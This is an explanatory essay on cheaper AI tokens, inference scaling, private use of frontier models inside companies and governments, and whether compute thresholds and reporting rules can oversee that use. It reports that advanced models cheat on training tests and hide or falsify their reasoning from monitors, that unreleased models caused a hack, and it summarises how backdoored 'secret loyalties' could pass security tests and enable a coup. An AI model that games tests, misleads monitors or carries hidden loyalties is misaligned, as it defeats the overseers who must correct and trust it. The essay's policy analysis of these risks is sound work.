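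Closed models are also getting cheaper. The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) that open models are therefore less of a threat to the leading companies than they appear. Users benefit from competition between open and closed models, but those who don't need the best model benefit most.

### Why bills rise while tokens get cheaper

Total spending on AI is the price per token multiplied by the tokens per task and the number of tasks. Suppose the price falls to a fifth of what it was, each task uses four times as many tokens, and a company runs three times as many tasks. Its bill becomes 0.2 × 4 × 3 = 2.4 times as large.

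Something like this seems to be happening. Even as the price per token fell for American businesses, Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, according to Fortune. Some of the increase came from new customers and new uses. But existing customers have also noticed higher bills, and in June Altman called token costs "a huge issue" (Morales, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman admits AI token costs*).

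A larger bill doesn't necessarily mean that access is getting worse, since some of it pays for the bigger jobs that Greenblatt described. Revenue figures can't separate that spending from spending on Ord's concern, extra inference on the same job.

Higher demand can also keep prices up if chips are scarce. Li Jia's *Altman: cheap tokens reshape the rules of start-ups* describes an interview at Stanford in which Altman compared AI to electricity, saying people would use more of it if it became ten times cheaper. He expected each person to eventually run tens or even hundreds of AI agents, and thought demand could outgrow the supply of computation for a long time.

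Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes Jason Li's estimate that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier agents at once, or roughly one for every 50 to 250 people in the world. The same hardware could run billions of agents based on efficient open models.

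## Private use by AI companies and governments, and whether regulators can see it

Ord told 80,000 Hours that he worried most about inequality arising outside the market. A company with a new model might use a million times the usual amount of inference for its own important purposes, or its home government might want to do the same. When anyone could use the best system for $20 a month, the public knew roughly what people inside the companies had. If the most expensive versions exist only inside a company, its systems could surpass human ability without anyone else knowing.

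Using a million times the usual number of tokens to answer a question costs less than it may sound. In his Forethought essay, Ord assumes that a GPT-4-level model normally uses about 1,000 tokens per answer, so a million times as many would be a billion tokens, which cost $40,000 at Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million. Reasoning models use more tokens per answer. If a normal answer takes 56,000, as each of the o3 preview's attempts did, a million times as many would cost about $2.2 million. OpenAI spent more than four times that on its Navier–Stokes proof, so at least one company already does private work on this scale, though that work was mathematics and Altman discussed it openly.

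It is less clear how much better the results would be. Under Ord's rule of thumb, six orders of magnitude of inference are equivalent to 4.2 orders of magnitude of pre-training, or slightly more than two GPT generations. But the gains often plateau long before that. Ord said in the interview that companies can't simply spend a million times as much money and see what happens, because models become incoherent over very long chains of reasoning unless the company trains them not to.

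### Using private inference to build a better model

A company can also use the expensive version of its model to train a better one, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero. Ord calculates that DeepMind repeated search (amplification) and distillation about 1,160 times, with 25,000 games in each round. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 40 days it stopped improving.

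Without search, the final model had an Elo rating of 3,055, about the level of a human professional. With search, its rating was 5,185. That gap implies that the version without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with it. If language models behaved the same way, a company could sell the distilled model to everyone and keep a huge advantage by running the amplified version itself.

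Ord gave the literal method only about a 10% chance of working for language models, though he thought there was a substantial chance that something similar would work. The gains might run out after a few rounds, or each round might need a larger model or take too long. As of October 2025, no AI company had visibly made it work.

The method also needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones. A game of Go has a winner, and a computer can check the answers to many problems in mathematics and programming. Politics has no comparable test. Ord's example was that a company can't send a regulator 10,000 emails to find out which ones are convincing. Repeated amplification would therefore probably make a model better at research and hacking before making it better at persuasion.

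### How exclusive access could lead to power

*AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. Coups have usually needed many people to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI can do their work, a leader could replace them with systems that obey only that leader. A developer could also build secret loyalties into military AI systems, which could pass security tests and later carry out a coup.

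The report's third danger is exclusive access, which is closest to Ord's concern. A few senior people in a company or government might have AI far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning, persuasion and hacking. They would not need an army at the start, because they could use the AI to increase their power until they could take over.

A company that uses its best AI mainly to build better AI might gain power unnoticed, because it doesn't need new customers or many new staff, which are among the usual signs of growing power. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) lists concentration of power inside AI companies among the risks of internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of a model for its own work.

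Most of this could happen without inference scaling:

| Step | Without inference scaling | What inference scaling adds |
|---|---|---|
| A small group has better AI than everyone else | Possible if the company delays release | Better results even from a model that the public can use |
| The AI replaces many workers | Possible with enough chips | Better work on hard tasks, but fewer copies on the same chips |
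| The AI helps to build its successor | Possible | Better training data, and perhaps repeated amplification |
| Outsiders don't notice | Possible if the company doesn't have to report internal models | Large gains without a large new training run |

Competition between companies is one reason to doubt that a group could get this far. If several companies have similar models, none has exclusive access, and Ord expected inference scaling to increase competition. Open-weight models are close behind the best public ones, but unreleased models matter more here. Competition is less of a safeguard if a government can take control of all the companies in its territory.

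A shortage of chips could also limit a group's private use of AI, since the company can't use the same chips to serve customers. Wiblin argued that if the first superhuman AI is very expensive to run, there won't be enough computation to run as many copies as a rebellion would need. He was talking about AI acting on its own, but people trying to replace an army or a civil service with AI would have the same problem. The shortage would matter less to a group that needed only a few excellent answers, such as a way into an opponent's computer systems.

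The group would also have to keep its plans secret from other employees. People at AI companies do talk to reporters, though they may not know what a few executives are doing with a model.

### Models that the public could not buy in 2026

In November, employees told reporters a good deal about unreleased models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who said both companies had models far more powerful than the ones they sold. Reportedly, an Anthropic mathematician had used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems.

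This is good evidence that the public no longer has access to roughly the same models as the companies, but not that anyone is using the models to gain power. The sources were mainly worried that the models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. That would also be a problem for anyone who wanted to use one in a coup, because they would need the AI to follow orders.

The safety case for keeping such models inside the companies is fairly strong. According to Mills, more capable models are better at cheating on the tests used to train them, and the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Unreleased models have already caused serious incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Releasing such a model to millions of people would create many more chances for harm. Staff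 at both companies were therefore debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

However, an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives some reasons to agree. Companies often let their own researchers use versions that comply with any request, and internal systems may be able to change code or start training runs. Keeping a model internal prevents misuse by outsiders, but it gives insiders the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors warn about. Mills describes a possible compromise in which outsiders get products for business, science or mathematics while the most capable models stay inside the companies.

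Claude Mythos is a milder case. According to Anthropic's November launch announcement, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Paying customers therefore get most of the model's abilities without applying, but those who don't qualify for Mythos can't buy the rest, however rich they are. Anthropic's staff had access before customers did. Charnock and colleagues note that employees used Mythos widely during the later stages of its development, and that the company reported an average fourfold gain in staff productivity from Mythos Preview.

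The US government has also sought early access. A June order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026). Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) adds that the scheme was voluntary and gave the government no authority to block a launch. DiMolfetta's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that a memo the same month called for deeper partnerships between national security agencies and AI companies.

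A 30-day lead is short. On METR's trend, the length of the tasks that AI can complete grows by about a fifth in that time. But an agency with a model that is unusually good at hacking could find many software flaws in 30 days and either help fix them or keep them for its own use.

The government took compulsory measures as well as voluntary ones. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July, after customers had been unable to buy them for 19 days.

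Lower prices help people who can't afford a model, but not people excluded for safety reasons or by the state. Frazier's monthly token allowance, for example, would not have given anyone access to the withdrawn models. The company or the government decides whether to end these exclusions, and outsiders can judge that decision only if they know what the model can do.

### Whether training-compute thresholds still work

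Regulators mostly identify the models that need extra scrutiny by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in floating point operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 uses 10^26. Ord's Forethought essay gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, below both lines, whose user then increases its inference compute 10,000 times. By his rule of thumb, counted in orders of magnitude:

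24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8

The result is equivalent to about 6 × 10^26 FLOP of training, which is close to Ord's figure of 10^27 and above both legal thresholds. The estimate is sensitive to the exchange rate between inference and pre-training. At the low end of the range from earlier research, ten times more inference is worth only three times more pre-training, and the estimate falls to 10^25.9 FLOP, just below California's threshold. At the high end, it rises to 10^28. The gains from more inference might also plateau before reaching these levels.

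Counting inference as well would be difficult. In the interview, Ord compared training thresholds to a law that covers automatic weapons but not other guns. Such a law regulates an object, whereas a limit on inference would regulate how people use a model, so the same model could be over the limit for one user and under it for another.

A single very large run would also be hard to detect. A million-fold run uses as much computation as a million ordinary answers. If each of OpenAI's 900 million weekly users asked one question a week, the run would add about 0.1% to the week's total. A run of a billion tokens would also be small compared with training, at one ten-thousandth of the 10 trillion tokens that Ord takes as typical for training a GPT-4-level model. Watching data centres would not help much, because a company can divide parallel attempts among several sites. A company could not hide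 giving every user a million times more inference, but it would not need to do that for its own secret work.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes the range of views. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Sara Hooker, 2024) argues that thresholds are shortsighted because the relationship between training compute and risk keeps changing and depends partly on how people use a model. Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos identified several ways for a developer to get frontier capabilities while staying under a threshold, including heavy use of inference.

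Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds as a first filter in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). A filter doesn't have to measure risk exactly, because it only lets regulators ignore the great majority of models and examine the rest more closely. By October 2025 Ord held a similar view. He pointed out that heavily trained models also benefit from inference scaling, so the most capable systems will probably still exceed the threshold. He suggested a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 FLOP for models trained to use large amounts of inference, but acknowledged that this would complicate the rules.

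The thresholds matter less for Ord's greatest concern than this debate might suggest, because the leading companies have already crossed them. Ord estimates that xAI used about 10^26 FLOP on post-training alone for Grok 4, which came out in 2025. The thresholds could miss a small developer that gets unusual results from a modest model, but regulators already know which large companies to watch. They lack information about how those companies use their models internally.

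### What companies have to report

Ord reads the EU's AI Act as requiring oversight only once a company places a model on the EU market. Kwon and Casper, who reviewed the law as of January 2026, think it covers more. The Act applies to systems that a company puts into service "for own use", and a model built into such a system may count as being on the market, though nobody has tested this reading.

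The EU's Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply with the Act, requires developers of covered models to update their reports when a model's capabilities change materially. It mentions an increase in inference compute as a possible cause, but the developer decides whether a change is material. Kwon and Casper also found that the detailed reports are required only for models on the market, so for a purely internal model regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety procedures.

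California's SB 53 addresses internal use more directly. It requires large developers to send the state a confidential quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects some employees who raise concerns. However, the state doesn't receive the underlying test results and has no independent way to check the summaries. Developers must also review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but the law doesn't define that word.

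Regulators could instead regulate models by what they can do. Ord suggests testing them with large inference budgets, so that a model doesn't look harmless only because the testers spent too little running it. The EU's AI Office can already designate a model on the basis of its capabilities, but California would have to change its law to do the same. The tests could be expensive, and testers with a budget of $10,000 might not discover what a company can do with $10 million.

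Another option is to regulate the company as a whole, whatever models it has and whether or not it sells them. Ord thinks the lack of transparency about internal models may strengthen the case for this. Regulating the company would avoid arguments about when a model under development becomes a product, though regulators would still need to find out what happens inside the company.

Charnock and colleagues propose that companies should disclose how their internal models compare with public ones, what staff use them for, how long they run without human direction, who has access, and which uses the company prohibits. Companies would also report the share of their internal inference that goes to these models, averaged over a month. They could give sensitive details only to regulators or trusted outside experts, since publication could help competitors or push them to move faster.

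The monthly average would show whether a company was moving much of its computation to internal research, but it would probably not reveal a single million-fold run, for the same reason total compute would not. Requiring companies to report their largest individual runs and the purpose of each would better address Ord's concern. Companies could still lie about these runs, so inspectors would need access to their records. Anthropic has set some precedent for outside access by letting a METR employee spend three weeks testing part of its systems for monitoring its internal AI agents. The employee found several new weaknesses.

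Governments are harder to oversee. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of inference and found that 15 relied on technology already in commercial use. But he judged none of them adequate against a highly capable state running the models itself. Reporting to the government also doesn't help much if the government is misusing the AI, unless the information reaches a legislature or court that can act on it. California law allows officials to pass companies' reports to the state legislature but does not require them to.
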